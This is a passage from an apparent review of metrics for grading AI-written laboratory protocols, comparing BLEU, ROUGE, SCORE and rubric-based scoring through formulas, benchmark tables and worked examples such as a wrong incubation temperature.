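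The output is compared with the reference only if it passes two gates; otherwise it scores zero. The format gate checks that the four parts are present and that a program can read the outline. The consistency gate checks that the outline and the prose have the same number of steps and that at least 95% of the terms in each outline step (all of them, if there are fewer than 20) appear in the matching prose step. This prevents a model from earning credit for a good outline with a vague protocol, but it doesn't catch errors that appear in both, such as a wrong temperature.

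The next term depends on the number of steps. If the reference has *N* steps and the candidate differs from that by *d*, the term is

$$f(d) = \begin{cases} \cos\left(\dfrac{\pi d}{2M}\right) & \text{if } d < M \\ 0 & \text{if } d \ge M \end{cases} \qquad M = \max(1, \lfloor 0.6N \rfloor)$$

For a four-step reference, *M* is 2. One step too many or too few reduces the term from 1 to 0.71, and a difference of two steps reduces it to zero. A further penalty applies if the steps average more than 30 words.

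The order term is 1 if the two sequences of actions are identical or if leaving out steps turns one into the other, and 0 otherwise. In Sun and colleagues' example, the reference sequence is harvest, lyse (break open the cells), centrifuge, quantify. A candidate that leaves out centrifuging gets 1, and one that centrifuges before lysing gets 0. They also describe a less strict version based on the longest common subsequence, which would give both candidates 0.75, but they prefer the strict one because even a small change in order usually makes a protocol unusable.

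A program then pairs steps that have exactly the same action, working from left to right. For each pair, the object score is the number of shared objects divided by the number of different objects in the two steps together, with some credit for partly matching names. The parameter score does the same with "subwords", the words or fragments of words that make up the parameters. It counts only if the object score is at least 0.5, on the reasoning that conditions mean nothing when applied to the wrong object. A position factor, *m*, reduces the credit for a step that has moved from its place in the reference:

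$$m_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \left(\frac{|i-j|}{N}\right)^{1.5}\right)$$

If a protocol passes both gates and has no overlong steps, the complete score is

$$\text{SCORE} = f(d)\left[\text{Order} + \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{(i,j) \in W} m_{ij}\left(\text{Obj}_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Par}_{ij}\right)\right]$$

where *W* is the set of paired steps. A perfect match gets 1 for order and 1.5 for content, or 2.5 in total.

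### A wrong temperature in SCORE

The running example needs two more steps to show all the terms at work. The reference is now:

1. add LB broth, 500 µl
2. incubate cells, 37 °C, 60 min
3. centrifuge cells, 3,000 g, 5 min
4. remove supernatant (the liquid above the pellet)

The candidate is identical to the reference except that step 2 has an incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C. Its actions, objects and order are all correct, so only the parameter score for step 2 changes. If the program splits the parameters at spaces, the reference has "37", "°C", "60" and "min", and the candidate has "4", "°C", "60" and "min". Three of the five distinct items appear in both, so the parameter score is 0.6. The step gets 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 instead of 1.5, and the average over the four steps is 1.45. Adding 1 for order gives 2.45 out of 2.5, or 0.98.

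The next table gives the results of other changes to the same reference, with each result divided by 2.5. The LB medium row is calculated on the assumption that partly matching names earn credit for the share of words they have in common.

| Change to the reference | Effect on the experiment | SCORE / 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C for 37 °C | fatal | 0.98 |
| "1 hour" for "60 min" | none | 0.97 |
| "LB medium" for "LB broth" | none | 0.88 |
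| Incubation left out | serious | 0.67 |
| Extra mixing step after adding the broth | none | 0.67 |
| "spin" for "centrifuge" | none | 0.60 |
| Centrifuging before incubating | serious | 0.58 |

SCORE clearly responds to both missing and misplaced steps, whereas step recall does not clearly respond to misplaced ones. But the version with the fatal temperature gets the highest score in the table, above three harmless changes of wording. A change to 38 °C would score the same as the change to 4 °C. Sun and colleagues standardise units when they compare the outline with the prose, but they do not describe converting units or comparing numerical values when they score parameters.

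The formula also limits how much any parameter can affect the score. If every parameter in one step of an *N*-step protocol were wrong, the score would fall by 0.5/*N* out of 2.5, or 0.2/*N* as a fraction of the total. The wrong temperature above loses 0.08/*N*. In a 12-step protocol that is about 0.007, only slightly more than the 0.004 BLEU deducts for one wrong token in a 641-token protocol.

Sun and colleagues defend this leniency. Partial credit makes training more stable, and they argue that researchers also accept minor errors of detail if the experimental logic holds. This argument is fair for minor errors but much weaker for errors that ruin an experiment, and SCORE cannot distinguish the two. A score that helps to train a model may be unsuitable for deciding whether to use a particular protocol.

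The result for "spin" looks worse in the table than it would be in practice, because Sun and colleagues give the model a list of allowed actions, much as *BioPlanner* does. For tasks with four or more actions, the list also includes one to four irrelevant ones. An evaluator who applied SCORE to freely written protocols would first need to merge synonyms. Otherwise, a sound protocol that used none of the reference's verbs would have no paired steps and would score zero for both order and content.

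Repeated actions are harder to score. Suppose the reference is "add buffer, add dye, mix" and the candidate leaves out the buffer. Working from left to right, the program pairs the candidate's "add dye" with the reference's "add buffer" and gives no credit for the object. The candidate then loses marks for the dye step, which was correct, as well as for the missing buffer step. This is likely to happen often, since "add" and "incubate" appear many times in biology protocols.

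### Answers longer than the reference

SCORE's step count depends on the reference being written at the right level of detail and covering everything the question requires. This can go wrong, as in one of Sun and colleagues' own examples, which asks how to fix and stain small clusters of cells for microscopy as part of a named protocol. The reference has four steps: wash the clusters, remove the liquid, incubate them in a fixative, and wash them again. xAI's Grok 4 answered with 13 steps, including treatment with antibodies and a fluorescent dye, and OpenAI's o1 wrote 19. Both answers get zero for step count, as does any answer of six or more steps when the reference has four.

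Sun and colleagues present these answers as overthinking, and someone who wanted only the four steps would find them unhelpful. However, the question asked for staining, and the reference has no staining step. A scientist who read an answer and the reference without knowing which was which might well have judged the reference incomplete. GPT-5 Chat built the questions and answers from published protocols, a second model reviewed them, and doctoral students inspected some of them, so a mismatch like this could easily go unnoticed.

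The overall results point to the same problem. Sun and colleagues also report the parts of SCORE as separate measures:

| Model | Same number of steps as reference | Exactly the same sequence of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Thoth | 53% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 11% |

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, is unlikely to contain more knowledge of laboratory work than GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2025. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Qwen3-4B on the more forgiving measures of order and content. It probably wrote more detailed protocols than the references, which lowered its scores on the strict measures. Thoth was trained on over 12,000 protocols in the same format as the test, so part of its lead may come from having learned how long the references usually are.

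These separate measures are still more useful than the single score, which hides differences in level of detail. A reader who sees a low step count next to a reasonable content score can at least suspect such a difference.

### Does the structure survive rewording?

All of these scores depend on a program being able to extract the same structure from two protocols that mean the same thing. *BioPlanner* and SCORE mostly avoid this extraction step by making the tested model write in the required form, but a protocol that already exists as prose has to be converted to that form.

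*LabCompiler* provides the best evidence so far that this is feasible. To prepare protocols for laboratory devices, Li and colleagues use a language model to convert each protocol into a graph of operations. Each operation has its materials, parameters and a list of the earlier operations it depends on. Fixed rules then translate the operations into 26 standard actions, such as liquid transfer, incubation and centrifugation.

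Li and colleagues tested whether wording affected the result by writing ten new versions of each protocol, using five kinds of change that should preserve its meaning: reordering the content, replacing words, adding context, restructuring the text and converting units. They compared the representation of each new version with that of the original. The average scores, out of 100, were 95.8 for including the same operations, 97.3 for keeping details such as materials and conditions, and 98.2 for keeping the relations between operations.

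The conversion should help with texts like candidate B from the worked example, which contains "0.5 ml lb medium" and "one hour". If it works as well as these figures suggest, B and the reference would end up with nearly the same representation, even though B's BLEU score is 0.15.

Two language models assigned the consistency scores, so the scores are judgments of similarity, not counts of identical fields. Even with a score of 97 for details, an occasional value could be wrong, and a single wrong value can ruin an experiment. The test also used only harmless changes. High consistency is good evidence that wording doesn't disturb the representation, but a representation that omitted all temperatures would also be very consistent. Such an omission is unlikely, because in a separate test the same two models gave the representations 96.2 for preserving the details of the source protocol.

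Several features of the representation in *LabCompiler* would fix faults in the scores described above, although Li and colleagues did not build it to score protocols against references. They graded repaired protocols with language models because valid repairs can differ in wording.

Numbers have separate fields for value and unit, so a program could convert 0.5 ml to 500 µl and detect that 4 is far from 37. A list of dependencies is also better for judging order than a single sequence. If a later step needs two buffers and neither buffer depends on the other, a candidate protocol could list them in either order without penalty. SCORE's strict order term would usually give one of those orders zero.

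Mapping steps to standard actions doesn't always establish whether they are equivalent. Li and colleagues list vortexing, shaking, stirring, inverting the tube and mixing with a pipette as five separate actions. The choice matters for fragile material such as long DNA, which vigorous mixing can break, but not for dissolving salt in water. Scoring the five as different would penalise harmless choices, while merging them would miss some real errors, so a person or model has to judge whether the difference matters in each case.

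### Different methods and missing references

Even a perfect structured comparison would measure only how closely a protocol follows its reference. For example, a reference protocol for removing bacteria from a liquid might say to centrifuge it and keep the supernatant. Passing the liquid through a fine filter also works, often better, but in SCORE, "filter" would match no action in the reference. A student model in *BioPlanner* couldn't suggest filtering, because its list of functions would not include it. That list makes scoring much more reliable, but it also reveals which method to use, so the test measures whether a model can reconstruct a method, not whether it can choose one.

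The problem also arises when the method is the same but the quantities differ. The reference for 0.9% saline uses 0.9 g of salt in 100 ml. A candidate that uses 9 g in 1,000 ml makes the same solution, but both values differ from the reference. A candidate that uses 9 g in 100 ml makes a solution ten times too strong, but only one value differs. If a score compares each value separately, the incorrect candidate gets the higher score. To avoid this, the program would have to calculate the concentration from the mass in one step and the volume in another, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SCORE does not capture dependencies between steps.

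Additional references help structured scores more than they help BLEU. An evaluator can compare the candidate with each reference separately and keep the best result, so a protocol that combines the temperature of one method with the time of another gets no credit for the combination. But a sound method that is missing from the references will still score badly.

If a new experiment has no reference protocol, precision, recall, edit distance and nearly all of SCORE can't be calculated. Only some checks of form still work, including the consistency gate and *BioPlanner*'s checks for missing units and arguments. In *LabCompiler*'s representation, an unknown number stays blank, so a program could list every liquid transfer that has no volume. Such checks are easy to run and would catch an instruction like "add an appropriate amount of buffer", but they wouldn't catch a wrong value, such as incubating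 *E. coli* at 4 °C.

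## Studies that set overlap scores against experts and other measures

To find out how often BLEU and ROUGE give misleading scores to protocols that models actually write, researchers have to compare the scores with another assessment of the same texts, ideally expert ratings or laboratory results. Very few have done this for laboratory procedures, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

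### Training a model on overlap scores

Sun and colleagues trained their protocol-writing model, Thoth, first on a large collection of protocols, then on worked examples, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They used their structured score, SCORE, as the reward. For comparison, they also tried a reward based only on BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

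The table gives results out of 100 on about 600 test questions. The last column is for a version trained with SCORE but without its terms for the number and length of steps.

| Measure | Overlap reward | Full SCORE reward | SCORE without step terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45.5 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 50.1 | 50.0 | 33.4 |
| METEOR | 43.9 | 47.4 | 21.1 |
| Keywords (F1) | 50.5 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
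| Same number of steps as reference | 44.5 | 53.0 | 4.2 |
| Same sequence of actions | 21.5 | 25.5 | 3.0 |
| Order (Kendall's tau) | 52.4 | 73.3 | 34.2 |
| Semantic alignment (objects and parameters) | 38.7 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The overlap reward led to a higher BLEU score than the full SCORE reward but lower scores on all four structured measures. Choosing between the two versions by BLEU would have favored the one that Sun and colleagues consider less usable.

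This comparison favours SCORE. The structured measures come from SCORE or closely resemble its terms, so a model trained on SCORE should do well on them, just as one trained on BLEU should do well on BLEU. METEOR and the keyword measure are fairer tests because neither reward included them, and the overlap-trained version scored about 3.5 points lower on both. But they still compare each protocol with the same reference, so the lower scores can't show that the overlap-trained version's protocols were wrong. The comparison includes no expert ratings or laboratory runs.

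The overlap reward doesn't seem to have made the protocols worse, either. On average, Thoth scored 11.1 points higher on the structured measures than a version with only the first two stages of training, and 10.7 points higher than the overlap-trained version. If both averages cover the same measures, training on overlap changed the average score by only about 0.4 points.

The largest gap, in Kendall's tau, is less informative than it looks. Kendall's tau normally runs from −1, when two lists have opposite orders, to 1, when they have the same order. Sun and colleagues describe calculating it only from matched actions, and their program accepts a match only if it comes after the previous match in both protocols. The matches are therefore always in the same order in both protocols, so tau can only be 1, or 0 if there are fewer than two matches.

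The averages of 52.4 and 73.3 would then be the percentages of answers with at least two matched actions. The published results fit this reading. On task types with about 50 questions each, most of the models' results are within a few hundredths of an even whole number, as yes-or-no scores would be. The overlap-trained version matched fewer of the reference's actions, but this figure doesn't show that it put them in the wrong order. The gap on the exact sequence of actions was only four points.

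The version without step terms provides stronger evidence against BLEU. Only 4% of its protocols had the same number of steps as the reference, and about a third had two or more matched actions. Sun and colleagues say removing these terms led to wordy or incomplete protocols. Incomplete ones seem more likely, because a protocol that only omits steps still gets full marks on SCORE's order term, so a model could earn a high reward by writing one or two safe steps.

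Yet BLEU was only 1.1 points lower than for the full SCORE reward, while ROUGE-L was 17 points lower and METEOR 26. A developer who watched only BLEU would have missed the collapse. The small drop in BLEU is surprising, since its brevity penalty should lower the score of very short protocols. It may depend on how Sun and colleagues calculated BLEU.

### Why GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o

Sun and colleagues also compared 24 models, including two sizes of Thoth. The table shows some of the results. The average covers five structured measures and four overlap measures.

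| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Semantic alignment | Average of nine measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoth | 43.6 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 30.8 | 48.0 | 40.3 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 36.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 29.6 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.7 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 32.8 |

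The same models score best and worst on BLEU and semantic alignment. The correlation between the two measures is 0.83 across all 24 models, but it drops to 0.22 without the two Thoth models and the three lowest-scoring models. Correlations usually shrink when the range of scores does, but this is a large drop. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, is nine points above Qwen2.5-Max on BLEU and four points below it on semantic alignment. On this test, BLEU could be used to identify the models that did very badly, but it was little help in choosing between similar ones.

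GPT-5 has the second-lowest average, below the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-8B. Some results support the explanation that its protocols were longer than the references. GPT-5 wrote the same number of steps as the reference 44% of the time when rescaling quantities, but only 2% of the time in troubleshooting, where an answer can include any amount of advice.

GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o on *BioProBench* tasks with fixed answers, where the length of a protocol cannot affect the score. It was right more often about whether a step contained an error (68% against 59%), answered more questions about protocols correctly (71% against 61%), and put shuffled steps into exactly the right order more often (49% against 42%).

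Length probably isn't the whole explanation. If the "order" result is really the share of answers with two or more matched actions, GPT-5 scored only 54%, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. Longer answers have more chances to match, so length alone should have raised GPT-5's score. GPT-5 may have used different verbs, or the scoring program may have failed to read some of its answers. The overlong answers that Sun and colleagues print come from Grok 4 and o1, so they don't help explain GPT-5's result.

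Whatever the reason, the average is a poor measure of what a model knows about laboratory work. Judged by it, GPT-5 would seem much less capable in biology than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 does better than GPT-4o on the fixed-answer tasks.

### Higher scores and more critical errors in patient protocols

In a study of hospital documents, automatic scores rose while experts found more serious errors. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite the "protocols" of molecular tumour boards in plain German for patients. These boards are groups of specialists who use genetic findings to recommend treatment for advanced cancers, and their protocols are clinical reports, not instructions for experiments.

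Pakull and colleagues had eight models write patient protocols and compared the results with 47 written by an experienced oncologist. The models wrote each protocol in two ways, from instructions alone and with an expert-written example for each section. Adding the examples raised ROUGE-1 and BERTScore for all eight models and improved their results on a readability formula, but a separate measure of complexity got worse for four models. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest, with its median ROUGE-1 rising from 0.53 to 0.67.

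Seven cancer specialists then reviewed that model's texts for 25 cases without knowing which had been written with examples. Two specialists independently read each text and classed an error as critical if it could harm the patient. Five of the 25 texts written without examples had at least one critical error, compared with ten of the 25 written with them.

The increase came mainly from content the model copied from the examples. In one case, the board had recommended considering the patient for a clinical trial. The model left this out and recommended olaparib, a drug that appeared in the example but not in the patient's record. An example can raise ROUGE by bringing the style of the whole text closer to the reference, while a wrong drug name lowers the score only slightly because it changes only a word or two.

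The increase from five to ten was not statistically significant, and the specialists reviewed only one model, so the doubling could be partly chance. But they marked 18 critical errors, in six texts, as copied from an example. A model without an example can't make this error, so the examples introduced a new risk, whatever their effect on the total. The study doesn't show whether ROUGE ranked the eight models correctly, because Pakull and colleagues chose the reviewed model for its high automatic scores.

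A model that writes bench protocols could make the same mistake by copying the incubation temperature from a sample protocol that the user provided only to show the preferred layout.

### Expert ratings of materials recipes

Only one published study appears to compare overlap scores directly with expert ratings of bench procedures. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) introduced AlchemyBench, a benchmark in which models write recipes for materials such as battery electrodes. Each recipe must include raw materials, equipment, steps and ways to test the product. Two OpenAI models each wrote recipes for ten targets, and eight materials researchers rated the 20 recipes from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

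| Score | Correlation with all eight raters | Correlation with the three most confident raters |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | −0.24 | −0.30 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, so they don't show that the raters preferred recipes with low scores. With only 20 recipes, the 95% confidence interval for BLEU's −0.23 is wide, running from about −0.61 to 0.24. Strong agreement between BLEU and the raters therefore looks very unlikely, but weak agreement is still possible. Two of the seven criteria measured how closely the recipe matched the published procedure or results, which favored overlap scores.

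The ratings are not a very firm standard, though. Most of the raters were master's students, and they often disagreed about the procedure itself. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around zero or below for none. It was 0.80 for the choice of raw materials but −0.58 for whether a laboratory could realistically carry out the procedure. The three most confident raters agreed much more on this second question (0.70). All eight raters agreed reasonably well (0.68) on the overall rating, which Kim and colleagues used for the correlations in the table.

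Language models used as graders agreed with the raters much better than the overlap scores did. However, *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) found that a model's choice between two recipes matched a simple rule about heating 70% of the time.

AlchemyBench doesn't show why the overlap scores failed. One possible reason is that some recipes were sound but differed from the published ones. *ReactXT* (2024), on predicting chemistry procedures from reactions, gives three examples of predictions that differ from the recorded procedure but could still work. The judgement that they could work ignored quantities and temperatures, so it is weak evidence that they would.

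### Evidence from other kinds of text

Agreement between overlap scores and human markers varies widely by field. *EuroExec* (2026) compared BLEU and ROUGE with human marks on 32 business questions that had expert-written answers. For individual answers, BLEU correlated with human marks at 0.27 and ROUGE at 0.37, and neither score produced the same ranking of the models as the human marks.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports a much higher correlation of 0.70 between BLEU and the grades of people who marked 45 solutions without knowing their source. This is probably because legal solutions follow a set structure and have to name particular statutes and concepts, so good answers share many words. However, BLEU's correlation with a language model's grades ranged from 0.58 on one collection of model-written answers to 0.13 on another.

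*Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, cites a study in which a language model's grades for descriptions of computer code correlated at about 0.25 to 0.45 with BLEU and ROUGE, and at about 0.70 to 0.85 with BERTScore and similar measures. Because the model graded descriptions of code rather than the code itself, these results don't show whether BLEU can identify code that works.

Laboratory protocols probably fall between legal solutions and business advice. A sound protocol for growing *E. coli* has to mention a nutrient medium and an incubation, but the author can choose the volume, the equipment and the amount of explanation. BLEU should therefore be more useful when the task specifies those choices than when a model designs the experiment itself.

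### The case for overlap scores

Overlap scores are much faster to obtain than expert ratings. The raters in AlchemyBench took an average of 23 minutes per recipe. At that rate, one person would need about 230 hours to rate 600 answers, the number in Thoth's test. A computer can calculate BLEU for all of them almost instantly.

The best evidence that an overlap score, which takes little computation, can be good enough comes from general chatbot questions. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 889 questions for which users of a public website had compared answers from two models. BLEU, with five reference answers written by other language models, agreed with the users' choices 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, which are language models trained to predict such preferences, agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 65.1% of the time.

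BLEU also worked as a training reward. Training with BLEU raised one small model's average score on four tests of general instructions from 34.3 to 44.6, while training with a reward model raised it to 45.9. BLEU was up to 48 times faster to calculate. Human evaluators rated outputs from the two training methods about equally.

These results are a good argument against dismissing BLEU entirely, but there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to protocols. Users of a chatbot website choose the answer they prefer, and they can't test whether a procedure works. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU agreed less with users when the reference and the answer differed more in length, and that it did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same correct answer in several ways. Protocols also vary in length and wording. For Thoth, a reward that included BLEU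 seems to have brought little improvement on the structured measures.

The study suggests a way to score protocols for new experiments, which have no human reference. An evaluator could ask several strong models to write reference protocols and calculate BLEU against all of them. The quality of the references would matter a great deal. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU agreed with users only 60.9% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer did. Even with strong models, repeating any mistake shared by the reference models would raise a protocol's BLEU score.

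Overlap scores make more sense for extraction, where the source text determines the answer. *ChemActor* (2025), which turns written chemistry procedures into lists of actions, uses BLEU and ROUGE along with exact matching and edit distance. A low BLEU score here usually means that the model changed or missed something. But *ChemActor* notes that these string comparisons can't properly capture what the actions mean. If the output has separate fields for temperature and time, comparing the fields takes no more work and shows which value is wrong.

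A fixed format can help even when the model has to write the procedure itself. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation*, trained a model called QFANG to write chemistry procedures using 24 standard actions. It scored 61.3 on BLEU, compared with 54.4 for GPT-5 with three similar procedures as examples. When GPT-5 graded the procedures, QFANG's lead was larger. There is no obvious reason GPT-5's grades would be biased towards a competing model, so their agreement with BLEU is some evidence for the ranking, but the comparison included no chemists' ratings. QFANG had also trained on over 800,000 procedures in the same format, which would help it match the references' style as well as their chemistry.

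Another advantage of BLEU is that the same text always gets the same score if the settings are fixed, but researchers do not always use the same settings. Thoth's 43.6 is an average of four versions of BLEU, whose scores range from 68.6 when only single words count to 23.1 for BLEU-4. Comparing the 43.6 with another paper's BLEU-4 would be badly misleading. With fixed settings, BLEU is still reasonable for detecting sudden changes in a new version of a model, preferably alongside ROUGE-L, which changed noticeably when Thoth's training collapsed, while BLEU barely did.

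### What a direct test in biology would need

No known study compares BLEU or ROUGE with expert ratings of wet-lab biology protocols, or with the results of running them. A study using expert ratings need not be very expensive. Researchers would need about 85 protocols to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3. If three experts each rated every protocol, at 23 minutes per protocol, the ratings would take about 100 hours in total.

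The study's design would matter as much as its size. Each experimental aim should have several protocols written by different models, because otherwise a score could appear to work just by separating easy experiments from hard ones. The experts should rate completeness and correctness separately. Unlike the raters in AlchemyBench, they should give no marks for similarity to the reference.

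## Rubrics for protocols that have no single right answer

A rubric replaces the reference text with a list of criteria that a good protocol must meet. For 0.9% saline, one criterion might be that the finished solution contains 0.9 g of salt in every 100 ml. A recipe that makes 100 ml with 0.9 g of salt and one that makes a litre with 9 g both meet it.

Using a rubric still requires deciding whether a protocol meets each criterion. In most recent work, a reviewer model reads the protocol and the rubric and gives the marks.

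Some rubrics apply the same criteria to every request. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used eight dimensions, such as scientific accuracy and communication, for 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific AI service. A general rubric like this is easy to reuse, but the grader has to work out what accuracy requires in each case. The three model judges in *K-Bench* ranked the nine systems in largely the same order but differed on which came first and on the absolute quality of the work.

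Other rubrics are specific to one task, so their criteria already contain much of the necessary knowledge. Liu, Ho and colleagues had 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience write 750 life sciences tasks for *LifeSciBench*, a 2026 benchmark from OpenAI and Tacit Labs. The rubrics for these tasks contain 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task.

### Rubrics from changes that scientists made

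Tasks invented by experts may not reflect the problems that come up in a real laboratory, so *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) started from laboratory records. The team compared 96 published protocols with versions on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work, that scientists had adapted for their own experiments. From each meaningful difference, they drafted a question that a scientist might ask and a rubric covering the change and its consequences for later steps.

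At least two reviewers, each with a doctorate and three or more years of experience, then rated every task. The team kept 149 tasks that reviewers gave one of the two highest ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, rubric accuracy and overall quality.

The model under test receives the question and the published protocol, can search the internet, and answers in free text. The benchmark tests reasoning about protocols more than writing them. Only 14 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure. In the largest groups, the model has to check a plan (38 tasks), interpret a measurement (35) or find out why something went wrong (29).

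GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, marks each criterion separately as 0, 1 (partial credit) or 2 (full credit). If criterion *i* has weight *w* and mark *m*, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

In an invented example, a protocol calls for a ready-to-use buffer, but the laboratory has only a tenfold concentrated stock, and a scientist asks what to change. Answer A correctly says to add 5 ml of stock to 45 ml of water, but it mentions pH without telling the reader to measure it. Answer B says to add 5 ml of stock to 495 ml of water, which makes the buffer ten times too weak, but it covers everything else.

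| Criterion | Weight | Mark for A | Mark for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilutes the stock tenfold | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Explains why the stock needs diluting | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Measures the pH after dilution | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Records the lot number of the stock | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score** | | 12/24 = 0.50 | 14/24 = 0.58 |

The answer with the useless buffer wins, even though its error is in the criterion with the largest weight.

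Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, had the highest average score of the nine models tested, at 59.2%. The others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Each model answered every question ten times. If only its best answer to each question counted, Claude Opus 5 would have scored 75.3%, still missing about a quarter of the credit.

Some of the lower scores have little to do with biology, because a refusal or an answer in the wrong format counts as zero. GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, misformatted 12.1% of its answers. Its average was 36.9%, but it would be about 42% if only valid answers counted, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's instead of below it. The penalty is fair for a developer who needs answers in that format, but the score on valid answers alone is more useful for judging how much a model understands about laboratory work.

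The scores also depend on the grader. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks, the average across models rose from 0.414 to 0.471. They report no significant difference between graders, but every model's score rose, and the 95% confidence interval for each rise excluded zero. Claude Opus 5 raised its own score most, by 0.106. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so it is better supported than the figure of 59.2%.

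### Deducting points for each defect

A rubric can also start from full marks and deduct points. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for two of the five dimensions in the 100-point scheme they used in *BioMARS 2.0*, a system that writes protocols from the literature and prepares them for laboratory robots.

| Dimension | Points | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 30 | Each required part of the experiment earns its weight; each unrelated procedure costs 2 points |
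| Accuracy | 30 | Each defect costs 1, 2 or 4 points |
| Logic | 20 | Each defect costs 1, 2 or 3 points |
| Structure | 10 | Five criteria earn up to 2 points each |
| Detail | 10 | The score is the average share of the source's parameters that the protocol keeps |

With deductions, the grader can penalize any defect, including one that nobody predicted. A list of positive criteria can miss such an error because no criterion covers it. But the deductions are small, and each defect counts in only one dimension, so an otherwise perfect protocol that incubates *E. coli* at 4 °C instead of 37 °C would still score at least 96 out of 100.

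Qiu and colleagues compared BioMARS with FlashRAG, a general toolkit for answering questions from retrieved documents, on 47 tasks with four language models. Software helped score the 376 protocols, and experts reviewed and confirmed the results. BioMARS scored higher on average with every model, including GPT-4o, where it averaged 86.7 and FlashRAG averaged 73.8. The gains came mainly from accuracy and detail. In a task on growing retinal tissue from mouse cells, BioMARS gave the oxygen level for each stage and a schedule for changing the medium, and FlashRAG left both out.

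That is a real improvement in completeness, but "accuracy" in this rubric means faithfulness to a source article, so a protocol that repeats a mistake in the article loses no points for it. BioMARS extracts operations, recipes and timings from an article and keeps them linked to each step, so a rubric that rewards keeping such details is bound to favour it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that BioMARS preserves more of its source, but much weaker evidence that its protocols would work better.

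### Scoring without any reference protocol

When no source article exists, the grader has to use its own knowledge to decide what a protocol is missing. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *From Intention to Implementation* for BioResearcher, a system that plans biomedical studies and writes the code for them. BioResearcher's studies involve only data analysis on a computer, but the paper's formulas would apply equally to bench protocols.

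A language model reads each section of the protocol and lists the steps that the section still needs. If the protocol has *n* steps and the model adds *a* more,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{n}{n+a}$$

The model also decides whether each step is free of factual errors. If *c* of the *n* steps are correct,

$$\text{correctness} = \text{BP} \cdot \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l > 4.42 \\ \max\left(e^{\,1-4.42/l},\ 0.5\right) & \text{if } l \le 4.42 \end{cases}$$

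where *l* is the average number of sentences per step and 4.42 is the average in 315 generated protocols. Luo and colleagues modelled the penalty on the one in BLEU, because short steps contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

Both formulas give higher scores to longer protocols, which greatly affects the published results. The table shows the averages for BioResearcher and three simpler systems on eight research aims. The last two columns are back-calculated from those averages, so they are approximate.

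| System | Steps | Sentences per step | Completeness | Correctness | Missing steps (implied) | Correct steps before penalty (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioResearcher | 34 | 7.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 18 | at least 90% |
| RAG | 9 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 13 | 97% |
| ReAct | 6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 10 | 97% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 6 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 10 | 97% |

BioResearcher's large lead in correctness, 0.90 against 0.48 for the other systems, comes entirely from the penalty for short steps. About 97% of the other systems' steps were correct, but they were so short that the penalty halved those systems' scores.

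BioResearcher's lead in completeness also needs careful interpretation, because the graders seem to have found more missing steps in its protocols than in the others but divided that number by a much larger total. An author could exploit this by splitting steps without adding information. A protocol that has ten steps and lacks five others scores 0.67, and splitting each of the ten in two would raise the score to 0.80 if the grader still listed the same five as missing.

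BioResearcher's extra detail seems to have been useful. Code written from its protocols ran successfully for 63% of tasks, while code from the other systems almost never ran. BioResearcher may well deserve first place, but "correctness" here mixes the error rate with the amount of detail, and reporting them separately would be clearer.

Completeness is hard to score because researchers may design different but equally valid studies. A step that one expert considers missing may be unnecessary in another expert's design. For this reason, Luo and colleagues left out completeness and the order of steps when they asked three experts to score 18 protocols. When a model lists missing steps, its list also depends on an assumed design, which is usually unstated.

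### Errors that should cap the score

In the buffer example, the ranking would be right if the dilution criterion had a weight of more than 7, the total weight of the other three criteria. An answer that met only the dilution criterion would then outscore one that met the other three.

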